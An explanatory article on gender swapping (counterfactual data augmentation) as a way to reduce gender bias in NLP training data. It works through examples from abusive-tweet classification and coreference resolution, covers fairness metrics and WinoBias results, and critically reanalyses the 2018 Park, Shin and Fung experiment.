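# Gender swapping as a way to debias NLP training data, and its limits

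## Why a classifier treats "woman" as a sign of abuse

Gender swapping is a way to reduce gender bias in natural language processing (NLP) by exchanging the male and female words in a text, so that "he" becomes "she" and "mother" becomes "father". Developers mostly use it to augment training data, adding a swapped copy of every text and training the model on the originals and copies together. To their knowledge, Zhao, Wang and colleagues were the first to propose this, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). In the same year, Ji Ho Park, Jamin Shin and Pascale Fung tried it on software that detects abusive tweets.

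In *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Park, Shin and Fung (2018) give an example of the errors they wanted to fix. A model trained on an existing collection of tweets classed the compliment "You are a good woman" as sexist. This mistake follows naturally from how such models learn.

### How a word becomes evidence

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "abusive" and "not abusive". A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each marked as toxic or non-toxic by human raters. During training, the model scores a comment, compares the score with the human label, and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the next score a little closer. Nobody tells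 the model which words matter, so it uses whatever helps predict the label.

Developers want a classifier to link insults with toxicity, but it also learns to link words that are frequent in toxic comments for other reasons. In the full Wikipedia collection, 9.6% of comments are toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports a figure of 57.4% for the 868 comments that contain "gay". These percentages imply that "gay" appears about thirteen times as often in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, which makes it strong statistical evidence of toxicity, much like a swear word. In the sentence "I am a gay man", the other four words are weak evidence either way, so "gay" determines the result. Early versions of the Wikipedia classifier gave this sentence an unreasonably high toxicity score.

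Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that can take neighbouring words into account, so it could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description. The fault lay in the training set, which had so few harmless uses of "gay" that the model made few errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. It had no such shortcut to learn for "feminist" and "atheist", which were about as common in the toxic comments as in the collection as a whole. Words like these, which name a social group, are called identity terms.

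The tweets behind "You are a good woman" have a similar history. Their collectors searched Twitter for terms common in sexist talk, such as "feminazi", and experts then labelled about a third of the roughly 18,000 results as sexist. Park and colleagues infer from the model's behaviour that female words were frequent in the sexist tweets and that the collection had too few harmless tweets to offset them, which is plausible given how the search worked. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) also note in *Lost in Moderation* that one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, from which the collection comes, so some of what a model learns as "sexism" may be that person's vocabulary.

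Besides biased sampling, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the make-up of the platform's users and the prejudices of the people who label the data as possible causes.

### Errors, scores and borrowed knowledge

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that it flags, such as the compliment above, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A false negative is an abusive text that it misses, and the false negative rate is the share of abusive texts that it misses. On a website, false positives silence people and false negatives leave them unprotected. Hartmann and colleagues found an extreme case of false positives when they tested commercial moderation services on 400 comments about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least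 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abusive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, 0.9 means that it ranks nine pairs in ten correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

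A model can acquire a gender association from text that its developer never looked at, because many systems in this field start with word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector), learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar ways, such as "doctor" and "nurse", get similar vectors. Embeddings also pick up stereotypes, so the vector for "man" tends to lie closer to the vector for "programmer" than the vector for "woman" does. Learning from a large body of text before training on the actual task is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is the further training on the task itself, usually with far fewer examples. For example, a developer might pre-train a model on news articles and then fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled tweets.

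Much of the early work on gender swapping concerned a different task, coreference resolution, which is working out which phrases in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The lawyer phoned the librarian because she needed a book", "she" refers to the lawyer. A system that has learned that librarians are women and lawyers are men may pick the librarian instead.

### Three things that go by the name of gender bias

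People use "gender bias" for at least three different faults, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

**Unequal mentions.** A collection may mention more men than women. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people and things referred to with gendered pronouns in OntoNotes 5.0, a standard training collection for coreference resolution, were male. The male mentions were also more than twice as likely to include a job title.

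A label is unequally associated with gender if texts about women carry it more often than texts about men. Zhang and colleagues write that an unbiased collection would satisfy P(*Y* | *Z*) = P(*Y*), where *Y* is the label and *Z* is the identity term in the text, so knowing the identity term would not help predict the label.

**Unequal errors** are a fault in the trained model. The model is free of this fault if its prediction *Ŷ* satisfies P(*Ŷ* | *Y*, *Z*) = P(*Ŷ* | *Y*), a condition known as equalized odds. Among harmless texts, the chance of being flagged is then the same whichever group they mention, and the same holds among abusive texts.

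The word "woman" can be evidence of abuse even in a collection that mentions men and women equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 1,000 texts about men, 100 of them abusive, and 1,000 about women, 300 of them abusive. A text about a woman is then three times as likely to be abusive as a text about a man. If the collection instead had 1,000 texts about men and only 100 about women, but 10% of each were abusive, gender would not predict the label at all.

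Neither necessarily produces unequal errors. A model trained on perfectly balanced texts may still inherit a stereotype from its embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model which gives the same answer to every text has exactly equal error rates for all groups but is useless. A model can even be biased when its average accuracy is the same for both genders. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, imagine a coreference system that correctly links women to "secretary" 60% of the time and men 20% of the time, with the figures reversed for "doctor". Its average accuracy is 40% for both genders.

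Mentions and association are properties of the collection, so a developer can change them directly by adding, removing or rewriting texts, and can check the result by counting before training. Gender swapping does this by pairing every text about a woman with a copy about a man that has the same label, as far as its list of word pairs allows. Changing the data affects errors only through training, so the developer has to measure them afterwards to see whether it worked.

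A model with unequal errors does not always treat people unfairly. It depends on how the model is used. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high. If a website deletes all comments that score above a threshold, people who write about gay life will have more of their comments wrongly deleted. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one as they clear it, those people's comments will appear sooner than everyone else's.

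### Why an ordinary test set looks fine

Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled texts held out from training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on "woman" or "gay" as a sign of abuse, because the held-out texts come from the same source and have the same skew.

A model that uses the shortcut can even score better on such a test. In 10,000 comments with the same proportions as the Wikipedia collection, about 54 would contain "gay", and 31 of those would be toxic. A crude model that flags all 54 would make 23 mistakes on them, while one that flags none would make 31. The model that treats "gay" as an insult is therefore better by the ordinary measure, and its 23 mistakes are less than 0.25% of the test, too few for anyone to notice in an overall score.

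Real results follow the same pattern. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples to the training set, the gaps in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by more than a quarter in total. The AUC on the ordinary test set only went from 0.960 to 0.959, so anyone looking at AUC alone would have missed the change.

Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in coreference resolution, though for a different reason. They scored systems with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds. On OntoNotes texts, a neural system scored 66.4, and it scored 65.9 when the genders were reversed, a drop that hardly suggests bias. On specially written sentences about people known only by their occupations, three systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. Zhao and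 colleagues think ordinary texts usually contain enough other clues that systems rely on gender only in hard cases.

Splitting the ordinary results by group can also miss the bias, at least when the measure is AUC. Dixon and colleagues construct a hypothetical model that gives inflated scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. Within the "short" comments, the toxic ones still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC for that group is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The AUC drops to 0.79 only when all the comments are pooled.

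Researchers instead use a template test set, which consists of artificial sentences that are identical except for the identity term, such as "He is happy" and "She is happy". Any difference in a model's answers must then come from the term. A possible objection is that nobody writes like this, and that errors on such sentences may not matter in practice. Sun and colleagues answer that people manage to avoid these mistakes, so machines should too. That seems right as a standard for a good system, but it does not establish how often the errors occur in real text.

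Most of the models in these experiments are small networks from 2017 to 2020, and their exact scores are out of date, but overall scores still hide unequal errors in current systems. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate-speech classifiers, using templates filled in for seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. Yet two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of these two models classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

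Here the error runs in the opposite direction from the 2018 tweets. Abuse of women gets through, while gaps in false positives largely disappeared once the wording was held constant. Wang and Song note that researchers had already reported the same gap in missed abuse for fine-tuned classifiers in 2021, so one fault has not simply replaced the other over time. Hartmann and colleagues queried five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they still relied heavily on identity terms, though the effect was comparatively small for female terms.

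Gender also affects current models on other tasks. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) had six large language models judge whether political statements were true, changing only the gender of the speaker's job title. The verdict differed between the male and female versions for 6.5% to 23.6% of statements, depending on the model.

### Remedies on the data, the model and the output

Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, groups the remedies by when they apply. Pre-processing changes the data and leaves the training procedure alone. It includes gender swapping and adding harmless examples of the affected words. In-processing changes how the model learns. In adversarial training, for example, a second network learns to predict gender from what the first one produces, and training rewards the first network when those predictions fail. Post-processing leaves the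 trained model as it is and corrects its output. If 80% of the secretaries in the training texts are women and a model predicts 90%, a constraint on the predictions can bring the figure back towards 80%.

These categories overlap. Sun and colleagues discuss debiased word embeddings (word vectors with an estimated gender direction removed) alongside the data methods, while Bansal counts the same operation as post-processing. Sun and colleagues also distinguish remedies that require retraining the model from those that patch a finished one, and this distinction may matter more to a developer. Gender swapping requires retraining, so it is available to someone who has the labelled texts and the resources to retrain, but not to a website that rents a moderation service or a researcher who prompts a large language model for a verdict.

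## How the swap is made and what it does to the data

A gender swap is a find-and-replace program that works from a list of word pairs, called the swap list. Zhao and colleagues drew their pairs from the OntoNotes texts, and Park and colleagues reused them on tweets.

### Building the list and applying it

The procedure starts by replacing names, because changing only the pronoun in "John went to his house" would give "John went to her house", where "John" still refers to a man. Zhao and colleagues used a program to find names and replaced each one with a code that stays the same throughout a document. "Barak Obama" became "E1 E2", and a later "Obama" became "E2". The sentence about John can then become "E1 went to her house".

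To collect word pairs, Zhao and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers saw every distinct phrase that might refer to someone or something in the development part of OntoNotes, the part researchers set aside for tuning their systems. Five workers marked each phrase as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones to refer to the other gender. Zhao and colleagues then turned the difference between the original and rewritten phrases into rules. For example, changing "my mother" to "my father" gave the rule "mother" → "father". Other common rules were "she" → "he" and "Mr." → "Mrs." A gendered word that never occurred in the development part got no rule.

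When workers replaced the same word in different ways, the program used the most frequent replacement. The exception was "her", which becomes "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her", so the program chose by whether "her" was a possessive or an object. Swapping from male to female is easier here, since "his book" and "I saw him" both take "her".

Zhao and colleagues then applied the rules to every matching word in OntoNotes and trained on the original and swapped texts together. The table shows each step of the procedure on one invented sentence.

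| Step (illustration) | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna Reed told her father that Mr. Cole had thanked her. |
| Replace names with codes | E1 E2 told her father that Mr. E3 had thanked her. |
| Swap words that have a single counterpart | E1 E2 told her mother that Mrs. E3 had thanked her. |
| Settle each "her" by part of speech | E1 E2 told his mother that Mrs. E3 had thanked him. |

The second and fourth versions go into the training set. In coreference resolution, the label marks which phrases refer to the same person. In the second version, these are "E1 E2" and both uses of "her". In the fourth, "E1 E2", "his" and "him" are in the same positions, so the label doesn't change. The label is simpler for a tweet classifier. "You are a good woman" is copied as "You are a good man", and both are labeled "not sexist".

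### The definition and what it takes for granted

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, arrived at the same remedy independently and named it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It covers any attribute, with gender as their main case. Let *D* be a dataset of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a text and *y* its label, and let *c* be the function that rewrites a text. The augmented dataset is

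*D*′ = *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}.

The function changes *x* but not *y*, so the method avoids the cost of labeling the new texts. Reusing *y* relies on two assumptions that the procedure doesn't check.

One assumption is that *c* changes only the gender. How closely this holds depends on the swap list. For example, Lu and colleagues' list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", which differ in tone as well as gender.

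The other assumption is that *y* is still the right label for *c*(*x*). This fails whenever the correct label depends on gender, as it might for a slur that people use only against women. A wrong label probably does more damage than an odd sentence, because it trains the model directly towards the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues put the assumptions in terms of probability. They imagine an ideal body of text, free of prejudice, and write *Q* for probabilities in it. *Y* is the label and *Z* the identity term, as before, and *X*¬ is everything in the text except the identity information. Gender swapping then assumes that

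*Q*(*X*¬ | *Z*) = *Q*(*X*¬) and *Q*(*Y* | *X*¬, *Z*) = *Q*(*Y* | *X*¬).

According to the first equation, any given content is equally common in texts about men and texts about women. According to the second, knowing the gender doesn't help you predict the label once you know the rest of the text.

Between them, the equations guarantee that gender does not predict the label. To find *Q*(*Y* | *Z*), take each possible content *x*, multiply the chance of the label given that content by the chance of the content, and add up the results:

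*Q*(*Y* | *Z*) = Σ *Q*(*Y* | *X*¬ = *x*, *Z*) · *Q*(*X*¬ = *x* | *Z*) = Σ *Q*(*Y* | *X*¬ = *x*) · *Q*(*X*¬ = *x*) = *Q*(*Y*).

The reverse does not follow, because texts about women could deal with different subjects from texts about men and still be abusive equally often. In that case *Q*(*Y* | *Z*) = *Q*(*Y*) holds but the first equation fails. Gender swapping therefore relies on a stronger assumption than necessary if the only aim is to stop gender from predicting the label. Zhang and colleagues object that the extra assumption is sometimes false, citing "He gives birth", which the swap produces but hardly anyone would write.

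### A thousand tweets

The swap's effect on a collection is easiest to see by counting. In an invented collection of 1,000 tweets, 120 of the 200 that mention women are sexist, as are 5 of the 50 that mention men and 75 of the 750 that mention neither.

The 200 tweets about women produce 200 copies about men, 120 of them sexist. The 50 tweets about men produce 50 copies about women, 5 of them sexist. A tweet without gendered words would produce an exact duplicate, and the formula above counts the two as one.

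| Tweets that mention (illustration) | Before: sexist / all | Rate | After: sexist / all | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | 120 / 200 | 60% | 125 / 250 | 50% |
| men | 5 / 50 | 10% | 125 / 250 | 50% |
| neither | 75 / 750 | 10% | 75 / 750 | 10% |

If the developer copies every tweet regardless, the last row becomes 150 out of 1,500, which is still 10%.

The swap eliminates the gap of 50 percentage points between women and men. Park and colleagues write that it "removes correlation between gender and classification decision", which is right as a comparison of female with male words. But tweets that mention either gender are now five times as likely to be sexist as tweets that mention neither. Before the swap, this was true only of tweets about women, and tweets with male words were no more likely to be sexist than tweets with no gendered words.

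A model trained on these tweets could therefore learn to flag "You are a good man" along with "You are a good woman", treating men and women equally but wrongly. A test that only compares results for male and female sentences would miss this, so a developer also needs to check how high the error rates are.

The new rate is an average of the two old ones, weighted by the number of tweets:

(200 × 60% + 50 × 10%) / 250 = 50%.

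The new rate is close to the old rate for women because there are four times as many tweets about women. With 50 tweets about women and 200 about men, at the same rates as before, both would end up at 20%. The side effect is therefore worst in a collection where one gender dominates and most of the texts about it are abusive. Searching Twitter for terms such as "feminazi" is likely to produce such a collection. The rates in the illustration are also plausible, since they are close to those for "gay" and for all comments in the Wikipedia collection.

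Swapping can't lower the shared rate, because every copy has the same label as its original. Adding harmless tweets about people would lower it. To bring both genders down to 10%, the developer in the illustration would need 1,000 new harmless tweets that mention a man or a woman, plus their swapped copies. Each gender would then have 125 sexist tweets out of 1,250. That is as many new tweets as the original collection held, so people are tempted to settle for the swap alone.

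Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) distinguish two-sided augmentation, which keeps the originals as in the formula, from a one-sided form that trains only on the swapped copies (*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*). In the illustration, the one-sided form would only reverse the bias, to 60% for men and 10% for women. It makes more sense as further training for a model that has already learned the original bias. A third option, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), replaces each text with its swapped version half the time. On average this gives the same 50% for both genders, without enlarging the collection.

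Swapping words from a list is still the usual starting point. Parihar and colleagues begin with this swap, then use a language model to rephrase the result in a fuller context. They compare their method with the word-list swap alone.

### From balanced data to a balanced model

Suppose a very simple classifier scores a text by adding up the weights of its words, and each gendered word has exactly one partner. Exchanging "woman" and "man" and all the other pairs throughout *D*′ leaves *D*′ unchanged, because it contains both versions of every text. If there is only one best set of weights, the exchange must leave that set unchanged too, so "woman" and "man" get the same weight. In the illustration, this shared weight would count towards sexism.

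A neural network has no such guarantee, because it can usually fit the same data in many ways, some of which treat the two words differently. Training on pairs makes equal treatment more likely, since the network has to produce the same answer for both versions to get both right. If it starts from pre-trained embeddings, these already represent "woman" and "man" differently, and training on the swapped texts has to overcome that difference.

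Some bias remains even with equal weights. The swap preserves the link between the label and every word that is not on the list. This is mostly intentional, because the model still has to learn which words are insults, but some unlisted words are more common in texts about women. If tweets about make-up are often sexist, for example, "make-up" will still be associated with sexism after the swap, and the model will be more likely to label harmless tweets about make-up as sexist. Most of those tweets are probably by or about women.

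In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a simple word-weight classifier to guess people's occupations from online biographies, then set the weights of all the words on their gender list to zero. Swapping those words could then make no difference to the classifier's answer, which is the best result gender swapping could achieve. For most of the 28 occupations, however, the classifier still correctly identified the occupations of real women and real men at different rates. The remaining words in the biographies evidently contained enough clues to gender, or to things that go with it, to produce the gap.

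### The coreference experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested their procedure on WinoBias, the set of 3,160 sentences about occupations that had exposed the bias of the three systems. Half the sentences are for development and half for the final test. Each mentions two people and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. The 40 occupations range from carpenter (2% women in US labour statistics) to secretary (95%). The sentences come in two types.

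- **Type 1** sentences require some knowledge of the world. AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias* gives the example "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with many pending cases." Only the sense of the sentence shows that "he" is the lawyer.
- **Type 2** sentences can be solved from grammar, as in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." The carpenter does the helping, so "him" must be the housekeeper.

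Each sentence has two versions, one with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, and the correct answer is the same in both. A version is pro-stereotypical if its pronoun matches the majority gender in the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical otherwise. The lawyer example is pro-stereotypical with "he". A system passes if it does equally well on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions in both sentence types.

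Some of these stereotypes are weak. Salespeople count as male although 48% are women, and editors count as female although only 52% are women. Including such occupations probably makes the measured gap smaller than it would be for carpenters and secretaries alone.

The table gives F1 scores on the Type 1 development sentences for the neural system, the best published system at the time.

| Training of the neural system | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Average | Gap |
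|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 76.0 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Names as codes, debiased embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 7.9 |
| Names as codes, gender swapping | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 1.1 |

Replacing the names with codes closed only four or five points of the gap by itself, leaving 21.3 points as published, or 22.3 as calculated from the published scores. Adding the swap reduced the gap to 5.9 points, slightly lower than adding debiased embeddings did. With both measures, the remaining gap of 1.1 points was not statistically significant. Since each measure left a gap that the other helped to close, the bias seems to have come from both the training texts and the embeddings.

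The average barely moved because, from the first row to the last, the anti-stereotypical score rose by 13.4 points and the pro-stereotypical score fell by 12.1. On the final test sentences, the gap between the two scores shrank from 27.2 to 2.1 points, and the average was 61.3 both times.

It makes sense that the average should stay the same. Suppose a system can work out 30 of every 100 sentences and has to guess at the other 70. If 70% of its guesses follow the stereotype, it gets 30 + 49 = 79 of every 100 pro-stereotypical sentences right and 30 + 21 = 51 of every 100 anti-stereotypical ones, for an average of 65. If retraining makes it guess at random, it gets 30 + 35 = 65 right in both groups, so the average doesn't change. In this example, the stereotype had helped in one half of WinoBias exactly as much as it hurt in the other. F1 is not the same as the share of correct answers, but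 the real scores moved in much the same way.

On this reading, many of the lost points came from answers the system had previously got right for the wrong reason. The swap spread the system's mistakes more evenly across both kinds of sentence but did not make it better at Type 1 sentences overall.

The results for Type 2 are more mixed. Together, the three measures narrowed the gap on the test sentences from 11.3 points to 0.4, but nearly all of this came from a fall in the pro-stereotypical score, from 88.6 to 78.4. The average score fell by 4.7 points. It had risen slightly on the development sentences, from 82.0 to 82.4, and Zhao and colleagues ran the final test only once, so the drop may be partly chance. Still, it casts some doubt on their conclusion that the measures did not significantly affect performance.

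The neural system scored slightly lower on ordinary OntoNotes texts, mostly because the names were missing. Its development score fell from 67.7 to 66.4 when codes replaced the names, and then to 66.2 when gender swapping was added.

Swapping the training texts can't remove bias that a system gets from elsewhere, as two other systems show. An older system learned from features its designers chose and relied on an outside list of how often each noun phrase occurs as male or female. With names replaced by codes, its Type 1 gap was 9.1 points. Adding swapped texts only reduced this to 7.7, but balancing the male and female counts in the list reduced it to 0.2. The third system followed fixed rules instead of learning from examples, so Zhao and colleagues could not retrain it, and its gap stayed at 39.2.

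They also warn that WinoBias can prove that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias. A system that passes has shown equal scores only for 40 occupations in two kinds of sentence.

### WinoBias since 2018

The gap also appears in newer systems. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) ran WinoBias on five language models with freely downloadable weights. All five did better on the pro-stereotypical sentences. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 89.0% of these correctly and 59.8% of the anti-stereotypical ones, and smallest for Qwen2.5-32B, with 96.7% and 90.0%. These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores from 2018. The models are also fairly small by the standards of 2026, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

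In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrinks as the models grow, from 20.0 points with 7 billion parameters to 11.5 with 14 billion and 6.7 with 32 billion. The average also rises, because the larger models improve on both kinds of sentence, and most on the anti-stereotypical ones. This differs from how the gap was closed in 2018. A model that can work out more of the sentences guesses at fewer, so stereotypes influence the result less.

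Marcuzzi and colleagues also made the sentences harder to read by adding mistakes typical of English learners. At the highest rate of mistakes, 30%, Qwen2.5-32B lost 5.8 points on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 11.3 on the others, and the gap between the two nearly doubled to 12.2. The stereotype evidently remained in the model and affected its answers more when the sentences were harder. Even the scores on clean sentences may be too high, because WinoBias has been public for years and may be in the training data of modern models, as *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns.

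## The 2018 experiment on sexist tweets

Park and colleagues applied gender swapping, previously used in coreference resolution, to text classification. They compared it with two other remedies on three kinds of neural network. All three networks are now obsolete, but the experiment is still worth studying because it shows how a model's errors can become equally common for both genders while remaining frequent.

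### Two collections of tweets

The main collection is the one behind the "good woman" error. Waseem and Hovy (2016) gathered most of it, as they describe in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* They searched Twitter for 17 terms and labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets they found, using eleven criteria. A tweet counted as offensive if, for example, it used a slur, attacked a minority or defended sexism. An outside reviewer then checked the labels, and 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. In one case, Waseem and Hovy had labelled the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist and the reviewer had not.

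The hashtag "#mkr" stands for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian television show whose female contestants attracted many sexist tweets. In those sexist tweets, "#mkr" appeared nearly twice as often as "women", and "kat", apparently a contestant's name, appeared more often than "girls". A gender swap does not change "#mkr", nor does it change "Kat" unless the developer first replaces names with codes, a step that Park and colleagues do not mention.

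Park and colleagues say they dropped the tweets labelled as racist, but this doesn't quite fit with their published figures of 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. In *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, Park (2018) counts 12,427 tweets with neither label, 3,864 sexist tweets and 2,059 racist ones. That makes about 16,300 tweets without the racist ones, 24% of them sexist, or 18,350 with them, 32% of them sexist or racist. Either the published figures describe the collection before the racist tweets were removed, or those tweets stayed in.

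The other collection, of 60,000 tweets, covers abuse in general. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) built it and describe their sampling in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. They planned to draw 87.5% of the tweets at random from Twitter's public stream. Since abuse is rare in a random sample, they added tweets that had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms. Crowdworkers sorted the tweets into four classes: abusive (11%), hateful (7.5%), spam (22.5%) and none of these (59%). Park and colleagues merged the abusive and hateful tweets into one class and everything else into another.

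### Three networks and 576 pairs of sentences

The networks differ in how they combine the words of a tweet. The convolutional neural network (CNN) scans windows of three to five words and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern it has learned. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the tweet word by word and updates a running summary. The attention GRU processes the tweet in both directions and learns how much weight to give each word. Park and colleagues started each network with word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, FastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia, or random embeddings. They ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results.

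To measure gender bias, they used Dixon and colleagues' program to generate 576 pairs of test sentences from templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "Being (identity term) is (adjective)". The identity terms come in pairs such as man/woman and male/female. The adjectives and verbs are either offensive ("stupid", "disgusting", "hate") or not ("friendly", "great", "respect"), in roughly equal numbers. A sentence counts as abusive if it contains an offensive word, so "You are a stupid man" and "You are a stupid woman" are both abusive, while the same sentences with "friendly" are both harmless.

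Two measures from Dixon and colleagues then summarise how unequal the errors are. FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set and FPR*ₜ* the rate on sentences about group *t*. FNR and FNR*ₜ* are the matching false negative rates. The false positive and false negative equality differences are

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*| and FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR*ₜ*|,

with one term in each sum for every *t* in the set *T*. Dixon and colleagues had about fifty identity terms in *T*. For Park and colleagues, *T* = {male, female}.

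With only two groups, the formula becomes simpler. Both have the same number of harmless sentences, so the overall rate lies exactly halfway between the male and the female rate. Each term of the sum is then half the distance between them, which gives

FPED = |FPR_female − FPR_male|.

An FPED of 0.25 therefore means that the network flags harmless sentences about one gender 25 percentage points more often than those about the other. FPED depends only on the gap between the two rates, so it is zero whether a network flags 2% or 60% of harmless sentences about each gender.

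Both measures also require a threshold. Park and colleagues used the equal error rate threshold, where the share of harmless texts a classifier flags equals the share of abusive texts it misses. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) object in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that such a gap describes the model at only one threshold. A website that uses a different threshold could see a different gap from the same model.

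### The bias before any remedy

Networks trained on the sexist tweets with pre-trained embeddings had an FPED between 0.254 and 0.365, and were always biased towards flagging female words. No network trained on the abusive tweets exceeded 0.045. Park and colleagues attribute the lower bias to that collection's size, balance and systematic sampling.

Random embeddings produced smaller gaps than pre-trained ones, which fits the idea that pre-trained embeddings carry stereotypes of their own. But the GRU with random embeddings, whose FPED was only 0.136, had an AUC of 0.536 on the templates, barely better than chance. Its smaller gap is not much of an improvement, because it could hardly distinguish "stupid" from "friendly".

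Park and colleagues also suspect that the architecture matters. The CNN keeps only the strongest matches and the attention GRU gives most weight to a few words, so a single word like "woman" may decide the result more easily than in a plain GRU. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With word2vec, the CNN's FPED was 0.263, only slightly above the plain GRU's 0.254.

### The remedies alone and combined

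Park and colleagues tried three remedies: gender swapping, replacing the word2vec vectors with debiased ones, and a form of fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they trained a network on the 60,000 abusive tweets, replaced its output layer, and then trained it more slowly on the sexist tweets. They hoped that training first on a larger, less biased collection would keep the network from relying too heavily on the quirks of the smaller one.

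The table gives the results for the GRU, always with word2vec or its debiased version.

| Remedies applied to the GRU | AUC, original test set | AUC, templates | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
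| Fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| Swapping and fine-tuning | 0.862 | 0.768 | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

Swapping alone removed about 85% of both gaps and lowered AUC on the original test set by 0.008. Neither of the other remedies reduced the gaps nearly as much by itself. Adding debiased embeddings to the swap lowered the FNED to 0.006, a gap of less than one percentage point between men and women.

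The CNN and the attention GRU started with similar gaps, but the swap did less for them.

| Remedies | CNN: FNED | CNN: FPED | CNN: AUC, templates | Attention GRU: FNED | Attention GRU: FPED | Attention GRU: AUC, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.263 | 0.635 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.631 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.333 | 0.337 | 0.627 | 0.291 | 0.330 | 0.656 |
| Gender swapping | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.676 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.667 |
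| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.157 | 0.096 | 0.647 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.689 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.302 | 0.240 | 0.650 | 0.310 | 0.212 | 0.756 |
| Swapping and fine-tuning | 0.163 | 0.122 | 0.671 | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0.814 |
| All three | 0.135 | 0.095 | 0.703 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.912 |

After swapping, the CNN still flagged harmless sentences about one gender ten points more often, and the difference in missed abuse was 16 points.

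Debiased embeddings alone raised the FPED of all three networks. Combined with the swap, they lowered both gaps in all three, though only slightly in the CNN. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) offers an explanation for the increase. Debiasing removes gender from words like "nurse" but leaves it in "woman" and "man", which can give a classifier a less noisy signal of gender. The classifier will use that signal as long as gender helps predict the label. The swap makes gender much less useful for predicting the label, which may be why debiasing works better with the swap than alone.

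In their abstract, Park and colleagues write that their methods reduce gender bias "by 90-98%". In the body of the paper, those figures come from a single case, the GRU with swapping and debiased embeddings, where FNED fell by 98% and FPED by 89%. That was the best of 18 combinations of network and remedies, chosen on the same templates used to score it. No combination cut the CNN's FNED by more than 56% or its FPED by more than 64%.

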